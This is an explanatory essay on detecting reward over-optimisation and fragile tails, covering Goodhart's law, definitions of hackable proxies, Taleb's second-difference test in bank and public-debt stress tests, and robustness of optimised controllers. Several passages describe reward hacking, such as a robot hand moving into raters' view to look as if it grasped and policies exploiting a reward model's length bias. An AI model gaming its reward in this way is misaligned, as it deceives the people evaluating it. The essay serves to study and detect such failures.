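# Detecting reward over-optimisation and fragile tails in learned objectives

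## Proxy objectives, over-optimisation and fragile tails

Reward over-optimisation occurs when a system learns by maximising a score, and the score keeps rising after the outcome its designers wanted has stopped improving, sometimes even as that outcome gets worse. The desired outcome is called the true objective, and the measurable score that training maximises in its place is the proxy objective. In a related failure, the average outcome stays the same but rare cases become disastrous. Both failures are hard to detect because the true objective is usually expensive to measure.

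For example, a school wants its pupils to learn, but learning is slow and awkward to observe, so the school watches test scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how a teacher might then raise the scores by training pupils in the general skill of taking tests, or by simply changing the marks. Changing the marks adds nothing to learning. Training pupils to take tests may do no harm, but it makes the scores a weaker guide to anything other than test-taking skill.

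Machine learning relies on proxies for much the same reason. Training needs a score for every output the model produces, but people's preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*), and nobody has a simple formula for truthfulness or safety. For example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted a language model that would summarise Reddit posts well. The usual automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. It is very easy to compute, but it agreed with human labellers only about 57% of the time on summaries from a conventionally trained model, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from their improved one.

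### From preferences to a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score outputs. Labellers read a post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. The published data contain 64,832 of these comparisons, and labellers spent thousands of hours producing the training set. The reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until the summary the labeller chose tends to get the higher number.

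The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The chance that one response is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding ten points to every score would fit the data equally well, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

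Next comes optimisation. A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing actions or outputs; for a language model, it is the probability of each possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and makes the high scorers more probable. The reward model has only seen certain kinds of text, though, and its scores become unreliable elsewhere. Designers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, and they measure the drift by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

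KL(new ‖ start) = Σ new(y) · log [new(y) / start(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equally often and the new one gives them 90% and 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Lambert (2026), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that practitioners call it a distance, although it lacks the formal properties of one. It is also silent on quality: a large value means that the policy has changed a great deal, for better or worse.

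Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty step by step to produce policies that had optimised an early reward model to different degrees, then asked labellers to judge the policies' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This is over-optimisation, which means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may score well on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of the true objective.

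Reward hacking is a narrower idea than over-optimisation. It means gaining proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy, without doing the intended task. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Its human raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight, where it looked as if it were grasping. This kind of behaviour can occur without over-optimisation, which is a trend across training, and vice versa. For example, a policy may learn to exploit a flaw on a few prompts while its average quality is still rising.

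### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general principle in 1975, when writing about British monetary policy. He remarked that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. Most people now know the principle as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

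Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest proxy scores also selects for chance errors that inflate those scores, so the true value falls short of the score. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into conditions unlike those in which people observed the proxy and the goal moving together. Causal Goodhart occurs when the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, as a teacher does by changing marks. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

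These mechanisms differ in how much harm they do. Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it can be mild. If goal and error are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an option with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one with a score of 8 has an expected true value of 4. Optimisation still raises the expected true value, but by half as much as the proxy score. Extremal Goodhart can turn gains into losses. Wang and colleagues describe it in language models, where strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak where further optimisation is useless and strong where it does harm, and they prove that the difference depends on how often the gap between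 measure and goal takes extreme values.

### Why an unhackable proxy is so demanding

One might hope to choose a proxy that optimisation cannot spoil. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), asked what such a proxy would have to be like. Write J for the expected total reward of a policy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

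J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises expected proxy reward but lowers expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their illustration is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. Any list that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms and at worst omits the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

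If the robot can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable even though neither reward has changed. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 from the proxy on average and is worth 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues show that this happens in general. The argument is short for policies that may depend on the past. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable, and that neither it nor the true reward is constant. Choosing at random between the best and worst policies at the start of each run gives a mixture of the two, and varying the odds gives a continuous range of mixtures from worst to best. Any other policy ties with some mixture on proxy reward and with some mixture on true reward. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture between them is better than the policy on one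 reward and worse on the other, which would make the proxy hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

A longer proof extends the result to policies that depend only on the current state. The result still holds even if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. Useful unhackable proxies are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite, as with the robot's eight fixed lists of rooms.

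A proxy is hackable if some switch between policies would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, even if training never comes near that switch. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also calls it too strict, and starts from how people choose proxies in practice, which is by looking at ordinary behaviour. Its definition requires only that a proxy correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as normal human driving. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

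In one traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Cars optimised for the proxy blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but stopped the drivers behind them from ever getting on. Average speed rose, but the true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

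A base policy gives an investigator a threshold to test against, which makes this definition more useful than one that nearly every proxy fails. However, a policy whose true reward has fallen well below its peak but still exceeds the base policy's is over-optimised without counting as hacking under this definition. Both definitions also compare expected rewards, which can hide large differences in how the rewards are distributed.

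### A falling average and a fragile tail

Suppose policy A always scores 8 on the true objective, while policy B scores 9 in 99% of cases and −91 in the remaining 1%. Both average 8, and neither definition of hacking distinguishes them. The choice between them might hardly matter for a movie recommender, but it plainly would for a system that doses insulin.

The tail of a distribution is its rare, extreme part, and B's tail is terrible. Small samples are likely to miss it. Someone who measures the true score of 100 of B's outputs has a 37% chance of seeing no disasters, in which case they would report an average of 9 and recommend B over A. If training had turned A into B, they would record the change as an improvement.

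The two failures therefore need different tests. A moderate number of true scores, taken at several points in training, will usually reveal a fall in the average true outcome. If the average holds steady but rare cases become terrible, the investigator needs far more samples or a way to make those cases appear more often in the sample.

Stress is one such way. If B fails whenever an input exceeds a fixed limit, and that input follows a bell curve, doubling the input's spread raises the failure rate from 1% to about 12% and lowers B's average from 8 to about −3. A still scores 8. Fragility is the degree to which bad tail outcomes worsen when a source of stress becomes more variable, so B is fragile and A is not. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012) links fragility to a response curve that bends downwards on the harmful side, so that each further unit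 of stress does more harm than the last. The second difference tests for that bend by comparing the average outcome at two equal and opposite perturbations with the outcome when there is no perturbation.

### What an investigator can observe

Training produces a proxy score for every output, but these scores alone are weak evidence of over-optimisation because they rise both in healthy runs and in runs where the model exploits the proxy.

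True scores are scarce and less reliable than the name suggests. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Many experiments use a larger "gold" reward model as the true objective instead of human judgement. This makes true scores easy to obtain, but the gold model is itself a proxy.

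An investigator can also change an input and record how the reward model's score changes. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edits shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators chose it 76.4% of the time. The test exposed an exploitable bias towards length without requiring a policy that already exploited it.

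A detector can use any of this evidence to raise an alarm, and how far to trust the detector depends on three quantities. Recall is the share of real cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real cases are.

If 100 of 10,000 outputs from policy B are disasters, a detector with 90% recall catches 90 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless outputs, it raises 495 false alarms, and its precision is 90 out of 585, or 15%. On a test set in which half the outputs are bad, the same detector has a precision of 95%. A researcher who plants hacks in half of the examples can therefore report 95% precision for a detector that would be wrong in about five of every six alarms in ordinary use.

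## The second-difference test in bank and public-debt stress tests

Bank supervisors also have to look for disasters that rarely appear in ordinary data. They use stress tests, in which a model estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession or other shock. The public usually sees the result as a pass or a fail, often based on very few scenarios. The best-known American and European tests after the 2008 financial crisis used one baseline and one adverse scenario. A bank that passes such a test might still fail under a slightly harsher shock, and the published result would not show this.

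*A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Taleb, Canetti and colleagues, 2012), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, proposed an addition to stress tests that takes little extra work. The tester runs the same model twice more, once with a milder shock and once with a shock harsher by the same amount, and checks whether the harsher shock worsens the result more than the milder one improves it. Taleb had adapted the idea from methods for finding hidden exposures in options portfolios.

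### Three points on a curve

Let f(a) be a bank's profit or capital under a shock of size a, and let Δ be the change in the shock. The second difference is

H = [f(a + Δ) + f(a − Δ)] / 2 − f(a)

If a larger a means a harsher shock, H is half the difference between the gain from a milder shock and the extra loss from a harsher one. The gain is f(a − Δ) − f(a), and the extra loss is f(a) − f(a + Δ). Subtracting the extra loss from the gain gives f(a − Δ) + f(a + Δ) − 2f(a), which is 2H.

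Suppose a bank's profits are −10, −20 and −60 at three equally spaced shocks. Compared with the middle shock, the milder one reduces the loss by 10 and the harsher one increases it by 40, so H is half of 10 − 40, or −15. A conventional stress test at the middle shock would report only the loss of 20.

A value of zero means that the response is straight across the three points tested, which Taleb and colleagues call robust. A clearly negative value means that the bank is fragile, because more variable shocks hurt it even if the average shock stays the same. A positive value means that the bank benefits from variability, which Taleb calls antifragility. The tester can divide H by capital to compare banks of different sizes. The paper offers H as a way to rank similar institutions and gives no cutoff for how negative it must be to cause concern.

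H also measures the error from treating an uncertain quantity as known. Nassim Taleb and Raphael Douady's *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* gives the example of a government that expects unemployment of 9% and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. Its model predicts a deficit of 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. If those two rates are equally likely, the expected deficit is 312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion more than the forecast, even though the forecast of average unemployment was correct.

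H depends heavily on Δ. For a smooth curve and a small Δ, H is approximately ½f″(a)Δ², where f″ is the second derivative, or curvature. Doubling Δ therefore roughly quadruples H, and two values of H are comparable only if the testers used comparable perturbations. If H grows much more than fourfold when Δ doubles, the curve probably bends more sharply further out. Taleb and colleagues set Δ to one or two mean deviations, where the mean deviation is a variable's average distance from its mean.

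### How a bent response produces a fragile tail

Banks respond in this disproportionate way for several reasons. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered a rogue trader's positions and sold about $70 billion of stock index futures in three days, which pushed prices down. Taleb and colleagues argue that ten sales of $7 billion, spread over weeks or months, would have cost far less in total. Forced selling can also weaken other banks by lowering prices, and those banks then have to sell too, lowering prices further. Regulation can add to the problem. If a rule requires capital against losses with a 5% probability, a trader has an incentive to take a position that loses heavily with a 4% probability.

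Taleb and Douady connect this kind of response to the tail of the outcome distribution. They start from a reference point Ω, such as the centre of the distribution, and a lower threshold K at which losses become serious. If p(x) is the probability density of the outcome x, they define

s⁻ = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, over all x below Ω

ξ(K) = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, over all x below K

The first quantity, the lower semi-deviation, measures the overall spread on the bad side. The second is the left-tail shortfall, which counts only outcomes below K and weights each by its distance from Ω. Fragility at K is the sensitivity of the shortfall to the semi-deviation:

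V(K) = ∂ξ(K) / ∂s⁻

For example, let outcomes follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and let K be −2. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the semi-deviation, from about 0.40 to 0.80, but raises the shortfall about ninefold, from about 0.054 to 0.48. Someone who slightly underestimates the ordinary spread can therefore badly underestimate the tail.

Investigators rarely know p(x) in the tail, so the definition is hard to apply directly. The theorem that Taleb and Douady call fragility transfer offers a way round this. Let X be a source of stress, with low values being bad, and let Y = f(X) be the outcome for the bank. (The earlier formula counted larger shocks as worse, but flipping the axis does not change the curvature.) Assume that f rises with x below Ω and that f(Ω) = Ω. Then Y is more fragile at f(K) than X is at K if, and only if,

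∫ w(x) f″(x) dx < 0, over all x below Ω

where w(x) is a weight that depends on K and on the distribution of X.

The proof compares V for X with V for Y. V for X is the share of the growth in downside deviation that comes from outcomes below K. Multiplying each slice of the distribution by the slope of f at that point gives the corresponding share for Y. If f is a straight line, every slice is multiplied by the same factor and the share stays the same. If f is concave (bending downwards), its slope is steepest far out in the bad tail, so the tail's share grows. Integration by parts turns this comparison of slopes into the condition on f″.

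The weight w(x) is positive in the tail if K is far enough out, which for a bell curve means more than about 1.585 standard deviations below the centre. For single-peaked distributions, w(x) turns negative nearer the centre. It follows that Y must be more fragile than X if f is concave in the tail and linear from there to the centre, a result called the fragility exacerbation theorem.

Taleb and Douady describe inherited fragility as equivalent to concave exposure on the left side of the distribution, but this summary is broader than the theorem. The theorem concerns a weighted total of curvature over the whole left side, so concavity in one place can be offset by convexity elsewhere. H measures curvature around a single shock, so using it to draw a conclusion about the tail requires some assumption about the rest of the curve.

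### Twelve large American banks

Taleb and colleagues tried the test on a stress test of 12 large US banks, identified only by number. The main scenario was a near-zero growth path for 2012–2016, in which GDP growth fell a cumulative 10 percentage points short of the IMF's baseline. They put its likelihood at about 4%, based on advanced economies from 1980 to 2010. They added a further 20% fall in house prices, trading losses of about 1.5% of total assets in 2012 and 1% in 2013, and a feedback loop in which lending cuts by banks slowed the economy further. The outcome measure was the Tier 1 ratio, a bank's core capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets.

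In the worked example, Bank 1's ratio fell to 1.639% in the main scenario. The ratio was 2.835% when cumulative growth was 1.5 percentage points (one mean deviation) better, and 0.373% when growth was worse by the same amount. H is therefore (2.835 + 0.373)/2 − 1.639, or −0.035. This is close to zero, so the ratio responds almost linearly to growth, even though Bank 1 is in serious trouble.

The bends were much larger when credit growth, credit losses and income all moved together. The table gives results for six of the banks, in percentage points of the Tier 1 ratio. The columns for worse and better conditions show how much further the ratio moved from the main scenario when all three drivers moved by two mean deviations.

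| Bank | Change in main scenario | Drivers worse | Drivers better | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −13.65 | −33.65 | +9.00 | −12.33 |
| 3 | −8.48 | −19.50 | +6.23 | −6.64 |
| 4 | −2.82 | −10.92 | +4.19 | −3.36 |
| 6 | −15.07 | −3.09 | +1.72 | −0.69 |
| 9 | +2.27 | −2.02 | +2.00 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −18.62 | −13.11 | +7.91 | −2.60 |

Bank 4 lost only 2.82 points in the main scenario and would have looked fairly safe in a conventional test, but it was the fourth most fragile of the twelve banks. Bank 6 had the second-largest fall in the main scenario, but its H was small because further changes in these drivers moved its ratio by about 3 points at most. Its loss from those further changes was still almost twice its gain.

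The conventional stress test's ranking agrees only weakly with the two rankings based on H, although Taleb and colleagues write that the rank order "tends to be consistent" across all three, with several exceptions. Based on their table, the rank correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) between the conventional ranking and the H ranking for all three drivers is only about 0.15. For the H ranking based on GDP growth, it is about 0.24. The two H rankings agree closely with each other, with a correlation of about 0.87. So H carried information that the conventional result did not, and the conventional result was a poor guide to which banks were fragile.

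Bank 6's result also depended heavily on which driver was varied. The combined test, which left out trading income, ranked it among the least fragile banks. When the researchers varied trading income alone by two mean deviations, Bank 6 lost 3.40 points on the bad side and gained 1.96 on the good side. Its H of −0.72 was by far the worst of the twelve. A supervisor who looked only at the combined ranking would have missed the bank's main weakness.

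A few values were positive, such as Bank 11's, where better growth added 1.68 points and worse growth removed 1.63. The researchers attribute such cases to shrinking balance sheets, because credit losses reduce a bank's assets and therefore the capital it needs. In the paper, they do not check any of these rankings against real bank failures, and the recession is hypothetical and the banks anonymous.

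### Public debt in seven countries

The second case study applied the test to the ratio of public debt to GDP. A higher ratio is worse, so the sign reverses and a positive H indicates fragility. The central scenario cut growth by 2 percentage points a year between 2012 and 2016 in seven unnamed countries. The researchers then raised and lowered growth by one or two mean deviations, calculated from each country's record from 1981 to 2010.

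All seven countries were fragile by this test. In Country A, one mean deviation of worse growth added 14.0 percentage points of GDP to net debt, while the same deviation of better growth removed 13.5, so H was about 0.3. In Country G the corresponding figures were 37.5 and 33.3, for an H of 2.1. At two mean deviations they were 80.1 and 63.1, and H reached 8.5. The central scenario alone would not have singled out Country G, because it added 23.7 points to that country's debt, less than in four of the other six.

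The common sign is less of a discovery than it may seem, because the model almost guarantees it. Debt evolves as

d(t) = d(t−1) · (1 + i) / (1 + g) − pb(t)

where d is the debt ratio, i the interest rate, g the growth rate of nominal GDP and pb the primary balance, which is the budget balance before interest payments. Dividing by 1 + g year after year produces a curve that bends upwards as growth falls. With a starting debt of 100% of GDP, an interest rate of 4% and a primary balance of zero, five years of zero growth bring the ratio to 121.7%. Growth of 2% a year brings it to 110.2%, and growth of −2% to 134.6%. H is then about 0.7 with no crisis anywhere in the model.

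The differences in size are more useful, though they combine the effects of volatility and curvature. Both matter to a finance ministry, but H does not separate them. Country G's growth may be more volatile than Country A's, which would make its mean deviation larger, and H rises roughly with the square of that deviation.

The model also omits the most dangerous nonlinearity, the debt spiral, in which more debt raises financing costs and higher costs add more debt. Taleb and colleagues warn of such spirals, but in their debt simulations the interest rate does not react to the growth shock. As a result, none of the three outcomes that enter H includes a spiral, and the test cannot detect one.

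### When the model's levels are wrong

Taleb defends the test by comparing it to measuring a child with an inaccurate tape measure. The tape gives the wrong height, but repeated use of the same tape will still show whether the child is growing. Taleb and colleagues argue that a stress-test model can likewise misstate the size of a loss and still correctly show whether losses are accelerating.

This is true for some errors. If a model's output is the true outcome plus an error, its H equals the true H plus the second difference of the error. That second difference is zero when the error is constant or grows linearly with the shock. A model that overstates every profit by 50 would therefore still give H = −15 for the bank with profits of −10, −20 and −60. A model that halves every profit and loss would give −7.5, which has the correct sign.

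An error that varies nonlinearly with the shock can give H the wrong sign. Suppose that the true profits are −10, −20 and −60, but the model leaves out forced sales and predicts −5, −19 and −30. The model is too optimistic in all three scenarios but still ranks them correctly. Yet its H is +1.5, so a dangerously fragile bank looks slightly antifragile. Such errors are a serious possibility in practice because models fitted to ordinary conditions are likely to be least accurate under the harshest shock.

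In a footnote, Taleb and colleagues list conditions under which the differences should remain reliable. The loss distribution should have a single peak, the model's bias should not change sign, and higher differences should not have opposite signs. Each condition guards against a tail that behaves differently from the part of the distribution the investigator can see. If there are two peaks, for instance, a wider spread may first fatten the tail and then thin it. If higher differences have opposite signs, the curvature can weaken or reverse further out.

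The bias of the optimistic model above keeps its sign, so requiring a constant sign is not enough to protect the three-point test. The condition on higher differences might exclude this example, if it means that the model's curve and the true curve must not bend in opposite directions. But checking that condition requires knowing which way the true curve bends, and someone who already knew that would have little need for the test.

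Taleb and Douady give a related but less demanding list for their measure of fragility, and they write that meeting any one of its three conditions is typically enough. The conditions are that the distributions are single-peaked, that the true distribution is always wider or always narrower than the assumed one, and that the fragility measure moves in one direction as the spread changes. These are conditions on probability distributions, and none guarantees that a bank's response to a recession has the right shape in the model.

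Taleb and Douady also concede that the test cannot detect a risk that the model omits, such as the chance that the other party to an option defaults. They reply that models tend to contain too many variables rather than too few. The fixed interest rate in the debt simulations is a counterexample.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model may contain a bend that the real system lacks. In the bank study, the researchers assumed that funding costs rise faster as capital falls, so part of the curvature they found came from that assumption. They acknowledge that an unexpected bend may be real or may mean that the model needs refining.

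Investigators cannot put a bank through the same recession three times, so they have to estimate the outcomes with a model. They avoid this modelling error when they can perturb the system itself, as with a trained controller or a policy optimised to several different degrees against a reward model.

### A collapse just outside the tested range

Even a perfect model leaves a gap. Suppose a bank earns −10, −20 and −30 at shocks of size 1, 2 and 3, then collapses at 3.1 and loses 500. A test centred on 2 with Δ = 1 gives

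H = (−10 − 30)/2 + 20 = 0

A second bank that loses exactly 10 more for each unit of shock, however large the shock, would produce the same three numbers. No calculation using only those numbers can distinguish the two banks.

The reason is clear if H is written as a sum of curvature. For a smooth response,

H = ½ ∫ (Δ − |t|) f″(a + t) dt, for t from −Δ to Δ

The second-difference test gives the most weight to curvature near the central shock, little to curvature near the ends of the range, and none to curvature outside it. The theorem about fragile tails, however, involves the entire left side.

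A wider perturbation would detect this particular collapse. With Δ = 2, the shocks are 0 and 4, the profits are 0 and −500, and H is −230. The IMF data contain a milder version of the same effect. When growth varied by one mean deviation, Bank 4 gained 0.76 points or lost 0.80, and its H of −0.02 ranked seventh among the twelve banks. At two mean deviations, it gained 1.48 or lost 1.94, and its H of −0.23 moved it up to fourth. H had grown about twelvefold, whereas a quadratic response would have made it four times as large.

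Taleb and Douady recommend trying wider ranges for this reason. If a bank reports a stress test with the stock market down 15%, they would ask for the results at 10% and 20%, and then at 25% and 30%. Taleb and colleagues suggest choosing Δ based on where the tester suspects a bend, and repeating the procedure with other shocks if the first result indicates fragility. That advice fails in the case described here, because a tester who gets zero has no reason to continue. Taleb and colleagues admit that there is no obvious stopping point and warn against any "pretence to complete knowledge" of the curve.

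A wider test is not always better, because it can straddle the threshold in the wrong place. If a bank's losses stop at 60 because it has nothing left to lose, its profits at three shocks might be −10, −60 and −60. H is then +25, which would count as antifragile. Taleb (2018), in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*, describes S-shaped responses of this kind, including harm that levels off once something is totally broken. Because the curvature of these responses changes sign, he limits claims about convexity to a stated interval. He is more careful here than in his paper with Douady, where they claim that the heuristic outperforms all other commonly used risk measures but report no head-to-head trial to support the claim.

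### Criticism and later uses

Much of the published discussion concerns antifragility in general rather than H itself. Aven (2015) analysed the idea from the standpoint of professional risk analysis in *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications*. Michael Shermer reviewed Taleb's *Antifragile* in *Nature* in 2012 and, by Taleb's account, implied that the link between fragility and convexity came from empirical data. Taleb replied in *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea* that the link is mathematical. In his view, an investigator needs only to assess whether an item is "accelerating towards harm or benefit", without knowing its history or being able to predict rare events.

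The reply is right about the theorem, since the response curve's effect on the average outcome follows mathematically once the curve is known. But finding out whether harm to a bank accelerates as stress increases requires observations or a model, and either can introduce the errors described above.

Later work has mostly narrowed the claims. *Working with Convex Responses*, an article on finance and cancer treatment, limits both fragility and antifragility to a specific range of variation and to one random variable at a time. The medical version of the test replaces shocks with doses. If giving a patient 140% of a dose and then 60% works better than giving 100% twice, the response is convex over that range. This is the same second difference with the same limits, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a 200% dose.

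In *Preparing for Black Swans*, Jin (2024) applied the idea to machine learning. He points out that Taleb and Douady's definition covers a single random variable, whereas a learning system makes many decisions while its environment changes. He instead uses regret, the gap between the system's accumulated losses and those of a sequence of better choices. A system counts as antifragile if its regret grows less than proportionally as the environment becomes more variable. Jin proposes this as a goal and acknowledges that existing mathematical lower bounds appear to rule it out in the worst case.

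In *Beyond Resilience*, a work on the security of industrial control systems, Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026) treat the logic of H as central but do not estimate H from their data. They argue that a convex response alone does not make a system antifragile. The system must also perform better after adapting to a disruption than it did before, under the same kind of stress. It may meet this requirement for one kind of disturbance but not another, much as Bank 6 looked sound until someone varied its trading income.

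They illustrate fragility with a system whose performance is 1 − 0.3ε², where the stress ε is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Its average performance is 0.975, a loss of 0.025 compared with no stress. The three-point test, with Δ set to the mean deviation of 0.25, gives a loss of 0.019. So even on a smooth curve with no hidden threshold, H at one mean deviation has the correct sign but understates the loss from variability by a quarter.

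## Optimised controllers under changed physics and changed weights

Engineers, unlike bank supervisors, can perturb the system itself. Control theory also gave an early proof that a controller can be optimal for its stated cost and still fail after a tiny change. By 1977 engineers knew that one standard class of optimal controllers tolerates large errors in the strength of its control signal, as long as it can measure the full state of the system. Most controllers have to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and nobody knew whether any guarantee survived in that case. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that none does for linear–quadratic–Gaussian (LQG) controllers, which are designed for a linear system with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise.

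### A tiny error in gain

Doyle's example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, which grow exponentially if left alone:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

A prime marks a rate of change, u is the control signal and y is the only measurement. The disturbances w and v are random noise with intensities σ and 1. The gain m sets how strongly the control signal acts on the system, and the designer assumes it equals 1. The stated objective is to minimise the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q penalises deviations more heavily relative to control effort.

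The optimal controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the states by simulating the system and correcting the simulation whenever its predicted measurement differs from y. A feedback rule then sets u to −f times the sum of the two estimates. The best strengths for the feedback and the correction are

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

If the real gain differs from 1, the filter simulates the wrong system and the feedback rule acts on wrong estimates. Stability then requires both

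A = d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and B = 1 + (1 − m)df > 0

The condition on B sets an upper limit of 1 + 1/(df) on the gain, and the condition on A sets a lower limit of 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df). With q = σ = 1, d and f are both about 4.24, so the limits are 1.056 and 0.875.

Doyle needed only these two conditions because violating either one proves instability, but together they are not sufficient for stability. The full Routh–Hurwitz test, the standard algebraic check for stability, also requires A(ab − A) > a²B, where a = d + f − 4 and b = (d − 2)(f − 2) + 2. This raises the lower limit to 0.921 and does not change the upper one. The gain can therefore rise by 5.6% or fall by 7.9% before the system becomes unstable. With the same q, a controller that could measure both states would remain stable at any gain above 0.47.

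Larger values of q and σ make the tolerance smaller and more lopsided. At q = σ = 10,000, the gain can fall by 0.95% but rise by only 0.0096%, about a hundredth as much. An engineer who tested only reductions in gain would greatly overestimate this controller's tolerance. Smaller values don't help much, because d and f never drop below 4, which limits the permitted rise to 6.25%. Doyle remarks that engineers had often raised q and σ as an informal way to make designs less sensitive.

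Other LQG controllers can have the same weakness as the one in Doyle's example. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) warn that an LQG controller might work very well at a gain of 1 and be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1. Doyle suggested making the filter deliberately suboptimal by designing it for fictitious noise. In his example, a filter designed as if noise of intensity one million entered only x₂ keeps the system stable for gains from about 0.52 to 6.05, again with q = 1. However, the LQG cost under the actual noise is higher.

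The second difference can miss this failure, as described for banks. With q = σ = 1 and a perturbation of 0.05, all three costs are finite. At 0.06, the higher gain makes the system unstable and its cost grows without limit. Doyle could find the stability boundary with algebra, but no such formula exists for a neural network that controls a robot, so researchers have to search for it by trial.

### Policies trained on one body

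In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) ran such trials on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. They used TRPO, then a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train separate policies with torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and tested each policy at other masses. Even slightly different masses made the robot fall over when it tried to move forward.

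Their remedy, also called EPOpt, trains a policy on many simulated worlds and concentrates on the ones where it performs worst. At each step, the algorithm draws 240 worlds that differ in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. It runs the policy once in each and updates it using only the fraction ε of runs with the lowest return, or total reward (24 runs when ε = 0.1). Starting this way made learning unstable because the policy had not yet found any good behaviour to preserve, so the researchers used every run for the first 100 iterations and only the worst fraction for the next 100.

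They then tested the policies over a grid of physical parameters. A return above about 2,500 roughly means that the hopper kept moving without falling.

| Training worlds | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One world with average physics | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All sampled worlds | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
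| Worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Varied training nearly doubled the mean but left a bad tail that the mean does not show. Concentrating training on the worst 10% of runs lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. But the 5th percentile was still low enough to suggest falls, and concentrating on the worst 5% hardly improved it. Rajeswaran and colleagues use the 10th percentile to represent the worst case, which makes the method look better here than the 5th percentile would.

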